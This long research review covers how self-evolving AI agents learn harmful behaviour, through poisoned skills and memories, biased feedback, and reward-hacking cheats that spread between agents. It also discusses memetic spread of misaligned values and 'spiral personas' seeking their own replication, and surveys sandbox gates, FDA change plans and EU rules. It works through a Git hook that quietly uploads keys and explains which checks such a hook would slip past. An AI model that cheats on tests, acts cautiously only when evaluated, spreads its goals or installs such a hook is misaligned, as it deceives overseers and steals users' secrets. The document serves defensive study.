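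The 546 successes cover only the first stage of the route. Chen, Jiang and colleagues did not run the poisoned skills, and they switched off SkillClaw's optional quality checks. Their attack succeeded less often, in 369 of 600 trials, on Trace2Skill, a system that analyses each record separately before combining the lessons. A trial rule accepted a pattern only if at least three separate users supported it. This rule blocked all 25 attacks, although an attacker with several accounts might get round it.

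Their attacker could write the records directly. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026) considers a weaker attacker, who can only submit tasks and has to get the agent to produce the harmful records.

Agents that follow a poisoned skill would also produce new records containing the harmful step, and the evolver might count these as confirmation from many independent users. Chen, Jiang and colleagues raised this possibility but stopped after one round of updates. A defect could also spread further through skills that call other skills.

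### Harm that builds up without an attacker

Stored experience can make an agent less safe even when nobody is trying to corrupt it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a coding agent spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and wrote down the strategies that had worked, with no change to the model's weights. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. When given its own notes, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

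The same work gave leading models a set of past cases with customer feedback, then a new case to handle. In more than 60% of the tests, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated whatever had earned good ratings, against the interests of the user or the business. A customer-service agent offered refunds nobody had asked for. A medical agent whose reassuring answers had received good ratings told a user with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing. The researchers wrote the past cases by hand, so the 60% figure measures how models react to misleading experience and doesn't show how often they acquire it.

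Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, followed the process over three rounds. After each round, the system saved the agent's answer along with feedback from a simulated user who liked risky shortcuts and disliked caution. The researchers also deliberately planted misleading entries in the memory at the start, so the feedback was not the only source of contamination.

The biased feedback made the model's behavior less safe, but the planted entries did more damage. In tasks that involved tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 already behaved unsafely in 73.5% of cases in the first round, and with the feedback this rose to 94% by the third. Without the feedback, the rate rose from 75.9% to 84.3%.

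A tool for correcting memories reduced unsafe answers much more than unsafe actions. In the first round, it cut one large model's rate of unsafe answers from 76.9% to 20.4%, but reduced the model's rate of unsafe behaviour in tool tasks only from 77.1% to 69.5%.

These results matter for poisoning because a hostile user could push the model in the same direction as honest users. If customers already reward unnecessary refunds, an attacker who wants more of them only needs to give the same positive feedback, and the operator would struggle to tell the attacker's feedback from the customers'.

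### Agents that copy one another

An agent can pick up a bad habit just by reading another agent's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade code that targeted particular tests and told the agents to report a task they could not complete.

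When working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of everyone's earlier submissions, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read the file still cheated. An accepted cheat suggests to later agents that cheating is allowed and shows them a method that works, and they can still learn the method from a rejected one.

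Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents where each agent could see six neighbours' work. Vaid planted one cheater in each network and marked nothing as accepted. When honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Warnings held it to 12%. The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

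The agents' weights did not change, so this is imitation within a task rather than lasting learning. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had seen an empty file. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

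The habit would last only if the system saved the accepted cheat in a memory or trained on it. Vaid leaves open what would happen then. A system such as SkillClaw, which searches its records for methods that worked, could easily save the cheat.

### Do values that seek influence spread best?

So far, the lessons have spread because a user or a system passed them on. In *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Alex Mallen argues that some could spread because the AI itself tries to pass them on. "Memetic" refers to ideas that are copied from mind to mind.

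Operators run many copies of a model at once. Suppose one copy, in an unusual situation, adopts a long-term goal that requires influence, such as changing how its developer treats AI systems. Unlike a preference for tidy code, this goal gives the copy a reason to make later copies share it, because they could then help. If copies can leave memories for one another, the goal may become common even if it started out rare. Mallen adds that many goals of this kind are dangerous, and that tests before release could miss one that arises only during use.

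The argument is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin, and Mallen calls the risk "currently speculative". A follow-up, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, cites a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X as an example of an odd trait spreading through public posts. The episode shows that a trait can spread after release, but not that Grok wanted to spread it. The follow-up considers deliberate spread, which would be more dangerous, still quite unlikely because current AIs are not reliable, stealthy or far-sighted enough.

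*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes chatbot characters, known as "spiral personas", that have persuaded users to post prompts that recreate them elsewhere. In the documented cases, the characters valued their own survival or replication. These cases may not be representative, because characters that made no effort to spread would have been much less likely to attract attention.

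Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested spread between agents directly. They used an automated search to find messages promoting causes such as whale welfare, AI welfare and AI supremacy that agents would adopt and pass on. In one experiment, pairs of agents talked briefly, then lost everything except what they had saved in files. If each conversation passes the idea on with probability p, the idea spreads exponentially when an infected agent meets more than 1/p others. If p is 16%, an infected agent must meet at least seven others.

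Some messages survived ten such steps. Harmful ones generally spread less well than benign ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all of them. In a separate test on a shared coding project, Gemini 3 Flash adopted AI supremacy, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the threat real but currently limited.

Their results support only part of Mallen's argument. The content of a message often faded while the urge to pass something on survived. One message about American dominance turned into a remark about the agents' dependence on Linux, but still spread. The urge survived partly because the experiment continued only with agents whose files seemed likely to pass something on. The researchers also built the urge to spread into every message, so they did not test whether an agent would develop it unprompted.

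The cheats in Vaid's study, by contrast, spread without anyone promoting them. When the cheater said nothing, 54 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 53 of 84 when it posted a message endorsing its method. For now, agents may pick up useful shortcuts from each other more easily than they pick up ambitions.

Mallen also doubts that ordinary training on human feedback would carry such values from one copy to the next. People decide which answers to reward, so a copy could not easily use the training to send a message to its successors. A hostile user weakens this safeguard because they may reward answers the operator would want to discourage.

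## What would it mean to test a learned behaviour in a sandbox before giving it tools?

To test a learned behaviour in a sandbox, an operator lets the changed system act on imitation files, accounts and networks, and compares its actions with those of the unchanged system. The changed system gets real tools only if it passes. Operators use filters and voting limits to try to stop a system from learning bad behaviour, and a sandbox test to look for any it has learned anyway, before it does harm.

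No single standard exists for such tests. Software engineers, researchers who build self-improving agents and medical regulators have each worked out parts of the procedure, for different reasons. Many of their checks show only whether a change works, which is much easier to determine than whether it is safe.

### One lesson, step by step

Suppose a coding agent writes skills from its users' sessions. Its users manage their code with Git, a program that records versions of a project. Git can run small scripts, called hooks, at set moments, such as each time a programmer saves a version. A few hostile users keep telling the agent that a well-run project backs up its settings, and they praise it for installing a hook that does this. The agent then adds a step to its skill for setting up projects, which installs a hook that uploads the project's configuration files to an outside address. Those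 files often contain passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to other services.

Criminals already steal such files through skills. *SoK*, a review of research on agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes a campaign called ClawHavoc, in which security researchers found 1,184 malicious skills in a public registry for OpenClaw. The main malware stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys from configuration files. People wrote and uploaded those skills, so the agents did not have to learn anything, but the hook would steal the same kind of data.

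The operator first records the proposed change and where it came from. For the hook, the record would contain the old and new text of the skill, the sessions the system drew on and the accounts behind them. Jiang and colleagues recommend cryptographic signatures that prove who published a skill. A signature would not help much here, because the operator's own software wrote the skill, as in SkillClaw. The list of sessions is more useful because it might show that the new step came from three accounts, all opened in the same week.

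The change then waits outside the live system while users continue to get the old skill. OpenClaw-RL has no such waiting period.

Next, the operator runs the changed agent in an isolated copy of its working environment. The copy contains an invented project, a configuration file with fake keys that appear nowhere else, and an imitation internet that accepts any upload and records it. The imitation has to be convincing. If the sandbox cuts off the network instead, the upload fails, the hook may exit without an error message, and the operator sees nothing wrong.

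The test would also miss the theft if it ended as soon as the agent installed the hook and reported success, because the hook uploads nothing until somebody saves a version of the project. The operator has to keep using the project as a programmer would, then search the recorded uploads for the fake keys. Reviewing the agent's changes to the code might not reveal the hook, because Git normally keeps hooks in a folder that it leaves out of the project's recorded versions.

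The operator gives the same tasks to the changed and unchanged agents, several times each, because a language model may act differently from one run to the next. Some of the tasks are ordinary and some are hostile. Invented results for the hook might look like this:

| What the agent does, in 50 runs of each test | Unchanged agent | Changed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the project set-up | 44 | 47 |
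| Uploads the fake keys during an ordinary set-up | 0 | 46 |
| Uploads the fake keys when a file in the project tells it to | 3 | 48 |

An operator who looked only at the first row would accept the change, but the second row shows the hook. In the third row, the unchanged agent already obeys a hostile instruction in three runs out of 50. An operator who rejected only changes that made matters worse would never catch this older fault, so a gate needs a fixed limit on harm as well as a comparison.

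The record from the first step helps the operator choose the tasks. It shows that users taught the lesson while setting up projects, so the test should include that task. The record also partly solves the problem in *LLM Hypnosis*, where nobody would have thought to ask the model about wags, because an operator with a list of the subjects behind each change would at least see wags on it.

### Real tools, a little at a time

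After a change passes the sandbox test, the agent gets real tools in stages. With read-only access, it can examine a real project and propose the hook, but cannot install it. With reversible access, it can install the hook in a copy of the project that the operator can delete. It needs full access to install the hook on a programmer's own computer, where the hook can contact outside addresses.

The operator has to sort actions by their consequences. Nobody can take back an uploaded file, but a careless designer might class uploading as reading because it changes nothing in the project. Even a request to open a web page can send out a stolen key in the page's address.

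Jiang and colleagues propose a similar four-level ladder for skills. At the lowest level, the agent sees only a skill's name and description. At the second, it reads the instructions. At the third, it can act, but only inside a constrained sandbox or with the user's approval for each action. At the highest, it acts on its own within set permissions. A skill that behaves reliably over many uses can move up, and a single safety violation should move it down.

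They warn that letting an agent read a skill's instructions is safe only if separate software blocks its tools in the meantime. Otherwise an agent that reads "install this hook" may install it. The same software has to decide which level a skill is on, because an attacker could claim a higher one in the skill's description.

Few systems work this way. Jiang and colleagues compare 19 agent systems and list eight as having no governance of skills. They list only Claude Code as using trust levels.

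The operator also has to keep monitoring the skill after granting it full access. Jiang and colleagues suggest alerts for unexpected tool calls, heavy use of resources and access to anything the skill doesn't need. A harmless skill can become dangerous when something outside it changes. Suppose the hook had sent backups to a company's own server. If the company later let the server's web address lapse and a stranger bought the address, the same code would start leaking keys. Jiang and colleagues also advise users to stay on a fixed version of a skill, so that a bad update doesn't reach everyone automatically. This is hard to combine with rapid learning, which is meant to send everyone the newest version.

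### Testing a behaviour and confining it

Many agents always work inside a sandbox, which prevents some of the consequences of their behaviour but doesn't test it. If a sandbox blocks outside connections, the hook can't upload anything, but the agent still installs it. If the programmer later copies the whole project folder to an unprotected computer, the hook would go with it and begin to work.

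A test gives the agent a chance to misbehave and records whether it does. Strict confinement can make the test less informative. If the network is blocked, for example, the test may not show that the agent would have uploaded the keys. The imitation internet avoids this problem by letting the agent send the keys without letting them reach a real destination.

An operator has reason to use both sandbox tests and restricted permissions. Restricted permissions can limit the damage from harmful behaviour that the test missed, and the test can reveal such behaviour before somebody relaxes the permissions.

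### What can an operator test separately?

The hook is easier to isolate and test than other kinds of lesson because it is stored in a skill. The operator can run the same agent with and without that skill and attribute any consistent difference to the skill.

| Where the lesson sits | What the operator can test | What the operator can remove if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The one skill, switched on and off | The skill, or its latest edit |
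| Memory | The one record, on tasks likely to retrieve it | The record |
| Auxiliary model | The whole new classifier or reward model, on known examples | The whole new version |
| Weights of the main model | The whole checkpoint | The whole checkpoint |

A weight update combines thousands of lessons. If users had taught the model the hook through votes and corrections, no file would contain it, so the operator could only test the new checkpoint as a whole, as Cursor does before each release. A failed test would show that something in the last batch of training had gone wrong, but not which conversations were responsible.

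The operator could try to find the conversations that caused a failure by retraining the model on half the data, testing it, and repeating the process with whichever half causes the failure. If one conversation out of 4,096 were responsible, this would take 12 rounds, because 2¹² = 4,096. If each round took as long as one of Cursor's five-hour cycles, the search would take 60 hours.

A real search would probably go worse. Poisoning through votes usually depends on many examples, and 100 were enough in *LLM Hypnosis*. If 200 hostile conversations were scattered through the data, each half would contain about 100, and both halves might fail the test. After a few more rounds, every part might contain too few to cause a failure, and the search would stop without finding the hostile conversations. It would be quicker to discard the checkpoint, but that would also discard everything useful the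 model had learned.

To make weight updates easier to separate, an operator could train a small add-on for each customer or subject and test each one. But add-ons that behave well alone may behave badly together, as happened with the changes in GPT-4o's sycophantic update, so the operator would also have to test the combination.

The same difficulty affects skills to a lesser degree. *COMPOSER*, an early program for learning planning rules (unrelated to Cursor's model), measured the value of a rule only in relation to a particular planner:

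*COMPOSER*'s utility(rule | planner) = utility of the planner with the rule − utility without it.

A rule that helps one planner may slow down another that already has a similar rule. In an agent, one skill might gather a project's settings into one folder for tidiness, and another might publish that folder so that colleagues can read its documentation. Each skill is harmless alone, but together they leak any keys stored in the settings. A library of 100 skills contains 4,950 pairs, so an operator can't test every combination thoroughly and has to focus on those that agents are likely to use together.

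### From planning rules to agent skills

The idea of testing what a system has learned before using it is decades older than language models. *COMPOSER* adopted a new rule only when it was highly likely to improve the planner. It was designed to correct faults in an earlier system, PRODIGY/EBL, which took shortcuts such as estimating some features of future problems from a single example.

By 2002, researchers were calling one version of the idea the "sandbox learning protocol". A paper presented that spring at *Safe Learning Agents*, a symposium run by the AI researchers' association AAAI, started from people's expectation that a machine that learns will improve and, in particular, keep solving every problem it could solve before. The sandbox protocol was an attempt to meet this expectation. The paper noted that the protocol does not suit agents that have to use what they learn almost at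 once, and described an incremental protocol for them.

The experiment used Blackbox, a planner that had done well in recent competitions, with a learning program that wrote rules to guide its search. Under the incremental protocol, Blackbox solved far fewer problems. Nobody was attacking it, so ordinary learning caused the damage. The experiment covered only one planner and one learning method, and it does not prove that a sandbox would have prevented the harm. But it is an early example of a trade-off that operators still face between testing what a system learns and updating it quickly. A test that took a day would remove much of the reason for updating a model within hours, as Cursor does, or within minutes, as Sona does.

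*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) later applied the same check to an agent built on a language model. GPT-4 played the building game Minecraft and saved what it learned as programs, with no change to the model's weights. For each task, it wrote a program, ran it in the game, and revised it after reading any error messages and reports such as "I need 2 more planks". A second copy of GPT-4 acted as a critic and judged from the state of the game whether the program had completed the task. Voyager stored a program in its library only after the critic confirmed success. If four rounds of revision failed, it moved on to another task.

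When Wang and colleagues removed the critic, Voyager discovered 73% fewer kinds of item. The critic also determined when the agent tried again and when it moved on, so not all of this drop came from letting bad programs into the library. The critic made mistakes too, such as not treating a piece of spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

The critic checked whether the program had done its job. That was reasonable in a game where, as Wang and colleagues say, the agent could do no harm. They advise adding human-made safety constraints before using the method on physical robots. The hook would easily get past a critic that checks only for success. The agent has set up the project and the project works, so the critic would approve the skill.

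### What MUSE-Autoskill checks

*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance system with a more formal check. When the agent lacks a suitable skill, it specifies what the skill should do, then writes the instructions and, if necessary, code and tests. The system runs the tests in a sandbox and registers the skill only once it passes. If a test fails, the agent reads the error, repairs the skill and tries again.

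Text-only skills and code without tests get a weaker check. For these, the system relies on whether the skill runs in the sandbox and on feedback from the task that produced it. Lin and colleagues say that passing is "not a guarantee of correctness", but they value having a record of the checks each accepted skill has passed.

This approach is vulnerable to poisoning because the same system writes both the skill and its tests. An agent that has learned to treat uploading configuration files as good practice may write a test that checks whether the upload works, so a skill that steals the files would pass. A safety gate needs at least some tests that the learning agent did not write and that hostile users could not influence.

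The system's results are good, but they do not measure how much the gate helps. Using GPT-5.5, the agent scored 47.0% on a benchmark of 75 practical tasks without skills, 53.4% with skills it had made itself and 59.7% with skills written by people. On the 47 tasks where it produced a skill, it scored 85.2% with its own skills and 81.2% with the human ones. But it had made each skill by solving the same task beforehand, so these figures are weak evidence of how it would perform on new tasks. The trial also compared whole agent systems and did not include a version of the agent with its tests switched off.

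Lin and colleagues also gave the skills to a different agent, Hermes, which improved from 37.2% to 51.9%. Being able to transfer skills is convenient for users, but a bad skill that passed one system's gate could work just as well in another agent that had never tested it.

Other developers check their agents' skills less. Lin and colleagues compare nine earlier systems and judge that two fully evaluate the skills they create, four do so partly and three don't do so at all. One of the two, EvoSkill, keeps a new skill only if it improves results on tasks held back for testing. The other, SkillGen, estimates each skill's net effect by treating the skill as an intervention. Both methods resemble the comparison with an unchanged system, but they measure improvements in performance and would need extra tests to detect harm.

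### How long does a test result last?

A test describes only the version of the model tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that this undermines the usual way of evaluating models, in which a government institute receives a model, tests it and writes a report. If the model keeps learning, people use later versions that the institute never tested. The report becomes less accurate with every update, at an unknown rate.

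The Initiative describes three ways this could happen to CodeBot, its imaginary coding assistant, without an attacker. CodeBot could learn more about breaking into computers by working with legitimate security researchers. It could refuse less, because users who object to a refusal often have good reasons, and helping them gets better feedback. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask, and behave more cautiously when it sees them.

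This argument applies most strongly to a model that changes after every conversation. Cursor's model stays fixed between releases, so the company can test every version that users receive, though it has limited time to do so. An automated suite of coding tasks can finish within a five-hour cycle, but a team of experts probing a model for help with biological weapons cannot repeat their work every five hours, so their results gradually go out of date as the model is updated.

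Testing continuously creates another problem, according to the Initiative, because the model may learn from the tests how to pass them. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping test conversations out of the training data, but can't eliminate it that way. An operator who discards every checkpoint that fails and continues training from those that pass is still selecting for models that pass.

One remedy the Initiative suggests is a drift limit. The operator measures how far the current model has moved from the version that evaluators tested, and a large enough change triggers a new evaluation. If a check compared each update only with the previous one and allowed the refusal rate for harmful requests to fall by one percentage point each time, ten updates could lower that rate from 99% to 89% without any of them failing. Comparing each update with the tested version would catch the cumulative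 fall.

The size of a change in behaviour is easier to measure than its harm, and this is a problem for a drift limit. Suppose drift is the share of test requests on which two versions of an agent behave differently. If one request in 200 involves setting up a project, an agent that installs the hook whenever it sets one up differs on 0.5% of requests. An agent that has stopped using bullet points might differ on most of them. A limit of 5% would then block the harmless change and allow the hook.

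The Initiative also proposes detailed logs of what the model learned from use, so that investigators can work out later how its behaviour changed. These logs would extend the sandbox procedure's record of sources to the system's whole life. Such a log can be quite precise for a skill, but for weights it can list the conversations in each update, not what the model learned from each.

Another suggestion is to separate a system's stable parts, which would hold its safety behaviour, from the parts that learn. Fixing an agent's weights and storing its lessons as text may not be enough. The coding agent in *Your Agent May Misevolve* refused far fewer harmful requests after reading its own notes, so text from the learning part can evidently override the stable part's safety behaviour.

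The Initiative hopes that researchers will eventually look inside a model after each update to check that the mechanisms behind its refusals are still there. It acknowledges that current methods assume the model doesn't change. Even if such a check becomes possible, it might not detect the hook. The agent treats the upload as helpful, so its refusal mechanisms could be intact but not activate.

The Initiative acknowledges that none of these remedies is fully developed, but it thinks governments have some time because the most advanced models do not yet learn continuously on a large scale.

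### Medical devices: agreeing the tests in advance

Medical regulators have dealt with changing software for longer. In the United States, a manufacturer must generally get permission from the Food and Drug Administration before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Getting permission each time would be impractical for software that improves every month. In December 2022, Congress passed a law that lets the agency approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

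FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan with three parts, which the FDA kept when it reissued the guidance in August 2025. The manufacturer first lists the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, test it against success criteria fixed in advance, and release the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. The plan can cover software that updates itself automatically, which the agency calls "continuous learning", as well as updates that a person approves.

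The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different hospitals or other sites. This would make it harder for someone who poisoned the training data to influence the test too.

The plan also limits what the software may learn, which a sandbox test alone does not do. If a plan covers only improvements in recognising skin lesions, and the software learns to recommend drugs, the manufacturer cannot release that change under the plan, however well it performs in tests. A similar plan for the coding agent might allow the agent to learn a team's preferred style and libraries, but not new places to send data. The operator could then reject the hook without proving that it was malicious.

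The rules also provide a modest safeguard against drift. Manufacturers bring many new devices to the US market by showing that they are equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under that plan. A series of small updates that the agency has not reviewed therefore cannot lower the standard for the next manufacturer's device.

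The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers don't need a plan. They can instead ask for permission each time they change a device. But a manufacturer that departs from an approved plan may be breaking the law, and the FDA can seek a court order or have the device seized. The rules apply to medical devices, so they place no duty on the operator of a general coding agent.

### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

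The EU's AI Act addresses both learning after release and poisoning, but only in systems it classes as high-risk. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers to prevent or minimise feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect the data it later learns from. For example, if a recruitment system recommends mostly one kind of applicant, employers hire mostly that kind, and the system then learns from hiring records in which other applicants hardly appear.

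Such loops also make tests less reliable. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model's outputs can change the data it later receives, so that the new data no longer resembles the data its developer used to train and test it.

Article 15 separately requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. It is unclear how this wording applies to a customer who casts dishonest votes from an ordinary account, because the customer has permission to vote, though presumably not to corrupt the system. The article does not prescribe a method. A sandbox test could help a developer show that it has complied, as could filters, limits on each user's influence or a backup system.

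These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for many systems, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed them when it took effect on 27 July. According to the law firm Garrigues, they now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as education and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery. A general coding assistant would not usually belong to either group, so even then Article 15 would not require its operator to look for the hook.

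## How well do such gates work in experiments?

Gates have worked fairly well in experiments so far, but mostly on easier problems than hostile users would pose. The two most direct studies appeared in August 2026. In one, an agent's new skills had to pass a series of checks, including trial runs, before the agent could use them, but nobody was attacking the agent. The other used hostile tasks, but its defence relied mainly on reading the new skills and did not run them to look for harm.

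### A gate for an agent that teaches itself

*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) followed an agent through five rounds of learning. The agent worked on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult jobs that an agent does by typing commands into an isolated computer, where a program checks the result. In each round, it tried every task three times and wrote short skills based on its attempts. All its saved skills were in its context in the next round, and its weights never changed.

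| Round | Tasks passed, no gate | Skills, no gate | Tasks passed, with gate | Skills, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

An agent with only three simple hand-written skills passed 46% of tasks. Without a gate, learning helped for three rounds, and then the agent lost most of its gains. Some of its skills gave bad advice, and others were harmless alone but conflicted with each other. The agent also saw its old skills when it wrote new ones, so it could copy their mistakes. Its pass rate fell the most on the hardest tasks, from 53% in round two to 35% in round five.

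The gate, called Verifier-as-Gatekeeper, hides each new skill from the agent until the skill passes several checks. A simple program first confirms that the skill has the right format. The system then runs the agent with and without the skill on 14 reserved tasks, and rejects the skill if it lowers the success rate. Finally, a language model checks the skill for invented facts, contradictions with existing skills and unsafe operations.

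Skills that pass alone may still interfere with each other, so the system also tests them together. It starts with an empty set, adds the skill that most improves results on the 14 tasks, and repeats this until no remaining skill helps. This method can miss the best set, but the 15 candidates form 32,768 possible sets, far too many to test.

Shang and colleagues then removed the checks one at a time. The full gate had reached 72%.

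| Check removed | Tasks passed in round 5 | Skills kept |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 70% | 37 |
| Replay on the 14 tasks | 62% | 45 |
| Review by a model | 68% | 40 |
| Joint selection | 64% | 58 |

One task in 50 is worth two points, so dropping the format check lost one task and dropping the model's review lost two. Replay and joint selection made a bigger difference, and both involve running the agent and observing the results. This supports the idea that an operator learns more from trying a skill than from reading it.

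But the replay measures whether the agent completes its tasks, not whether it does any damage, so the key-stealing Git hook would pass. Only the model's review is supposed to catch unsafe operations, and the study did not measure how often it did.

Replay also takes a lot of computation. The ungated agent wrote 35 skills in its first round, and running the agent on 14 tasks for each one would take 490 runs, compared with 150 for the round's own work. The format check would remove some candidates first, and the agent later saves some computation by reading fewer skills, but a system that updates every few hours might not have time for replay.

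### Deleting bad skills afterwards

When Shang and colleagues accepted every skill and deleted the bad ones later, they regained little of the lost performance. The ungated library's performance had fallen by 12.3 points between rounds three and five, and deleting the eight skills identified as harmful recovered only 1.7 points, less than one task in 50.

The agent had already used the deleted skills to write others. In round three, for example, it wrote a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in Git, then drew on it in round four to write skills for two other Git operations, merging and rebasing. Those two skills remained after the original was deleted and continued to cause failures.

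The team then deleted the harmful skills and everything descended from them. This recovered 6.7 of the 12.3 points, but it required complete records of which skills the agent had in view whenever it wrote a new one. Existing skill libraries generally don't keep such records, so an operator who plans to rely on deletion would need to start keeping them before anything goes wrong.

Shang and colleagues go too far in concluding that no clean-up can restore the earlier performance. An operator who had saved the whole library after round three could restore it and return to about 62%. Doing so would discard everything the agent had learned since, and the restored library could still contain faults that later skills would copy. Their result is better evidence against deleting individual skills than against rolling back to a saved version.

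### How much does the Tencent result prove?

The defects in this experiment were accidental. An attacker who knew that skills had to pass a replay would try to write one that improved the agent's results but also did something harmful.

Fourteen tasks also cannot cover much of an agent's work. Suppose a skill spoils one kind of task that makes up 5% of users' requests. The chance that 14 randomly chosen tasks include none of that kind is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%, so the gate would approve the skill about half the time because it never tested that kind of task.

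The main figures come from the same 50 tasks that the agent learned from, so they partly reflect practice on those tasks. Shang and colleagues also tested the gated library on 25 tasks they had kept separate. It raised the agent's score from 32% to 44%, or from eight tasks to 11. It also raised the scores of four other models, which had played no part in writing it, by 8 to 16 percentage points. But the team gives no result for the ungated library on these 25 tasks, so the results don't show whether the gate contributed to these gains.

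The only comparison on unfamiliar tasks used a different benchmark, InterCode, where each task calls for a single command. Of its 200 tasks, the agent passed 115 with the hand-written skills, 131 with the ungated library and 138 with the gated one. The seven-task difference between the two libraries could easily be luck. The ungated library still did better than the hand-written skills on these short tasks, which suggests that bad skills do more damage in long ones.

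Even on the original 50 tasks, the ungated agent's fall from 62% to 50% amounts to only six tasks. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error overlap in the middle rounds, and they rely on the different shapes of the two curves. The final gap of 11 tasks is harder to attribute to chance. Repeating all five rounds several times would give more convincing evidence than one curve for each method.

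### What happens when some of the tasks are hostile?

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that learn from both hostile and ordinary tasks. The benchmark has 525 tasks, divided into 25 episodes of 21. Each episode alternates between groups of three hostile tasks and three related ordinary ones until the agent has done nine of each. The agent can update its skills after every group of three. The episode ends with three ordinary tasks in a new session.

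The agent gets a fresh sandbox and a new conversation for every task, and only its skill library carries over. If the agent causes harm in a new session that it would not otherwise have caused, the library is the likely source.

One episode closely matches the key-stealing hook example. A user asks Claude Code to install a Git hook that sends local configuration files to a "team" address, and to save this as the standard way of working. Much later, the agent gets a different request, for only the usual Git hooks in a new copy of a project. It finds its saved skill and writes a hook that sends the project's private settings to an outside address. Without the skill, the agent writes a harmless hook.

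The team tested four agents with various methods of learning skills, in 21 combinations. All 21 produced unsafe skills. In 19, the agent retrieved an unsafe skill in the new session, and in 15 it then did harm. Every agent did harm in 25% to 31% of new-session tasks when it used the EvoSkill method, and none did harm with SkillOpt.

The later steps therefore stopped some bad lessons, although the records are imperfect. In one combination, the agent did harm in 21 tasks but retrieved a skill marked as unsafe in only 19, so in at least two tasks the harm came from a skill that the automated judge had passed or by a route it did not detect.

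When Mao and colleagues replaced the hostile tasks with ordinary ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, which is good evidence that the hostile tasks caused most of the harm. General usefulness would have been a poor warning sign, because learning made the agents better at ordinary work in 15 of the 21 combinations.

A few hostile tasks were enough to do this. In a separate experiment with two combinations, harm rose from 16.0% of new-session tasks with no hostile tasks to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The 16.0% starting point is puzzling, because agents without learned skills did almost no harm in the main tests. One of the two combinations also did harm about twice as often here as in the main experiment (34.7% against 16.0%). The paper explains neither discrepancy, so the rise within this experiment is more informative than the exact percentages.

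All four agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, which was easy to misuse. Even without learned skills, the agents completed between 44% and 65% of the hostile tasks. A model that refused more hostile tasks would have had fewer harmful successes to learn from. Half of the learning tasks in each episode were hostile, which is more than most operators would expect, though an attacker might reach that share on an obscure subject.

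SkillOpt had a kind of gate, which replayed tasks with each proposed edit and accepted the edit only if the score improved. For hostile tasks, the score measured whether the agent achieved the harmful goal, so the gate could approve an edit because it helped the attacker. SkillOpt still wrote unsafe skills with all four agents. Its gate may have helped prevent harm in the new session, but SkillClaw, which had no gate, also did no harm there when paired with Claude Code. An operator who took test tasks from users' requests and scored the results by users' satisfaction would risk building a gate that approves edits that help an attacker.

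### SafeEvolve: checking skills when agents write and reuse them

Mao and colleagues also built a defence called SafeEvolve. When the agent proposes a skill, a language model gives it a risk score and marks any unsafe passages. Another model may delete or narrow those passages but cannot add anything. The system uses the edited version if it still loads and has a lower risk score. If two repair attempts fail, the system adds the original skill to the library with a warning.

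SafeEvolve therefore doesn't block a skill that it judges unsafe. Instead, its library favours skills that seem useful and low-risk, and retires a skill after two harmful uses or if its risk score is high enough. Waiting for harmful uses is fine in a benchmark where every secret is fake, but with real tools, two people's secret keys might leak before the library retired the skill. The system would also need a reliable way to detect the leaks.

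The team tested SafeEvolve on OpenClaw with two learning methods, AutoSkill and EvoSkill. Each had 75 new-session tasks, so the published percentages correspond to these counts out of 150:

| Defence | Harmful tasks | Tasks completed usefully | Tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 80 | 53 |
| Usefulness records only | 12 | 108 | 46 |
| ClawKeeper | 11 | 89 | 38 |
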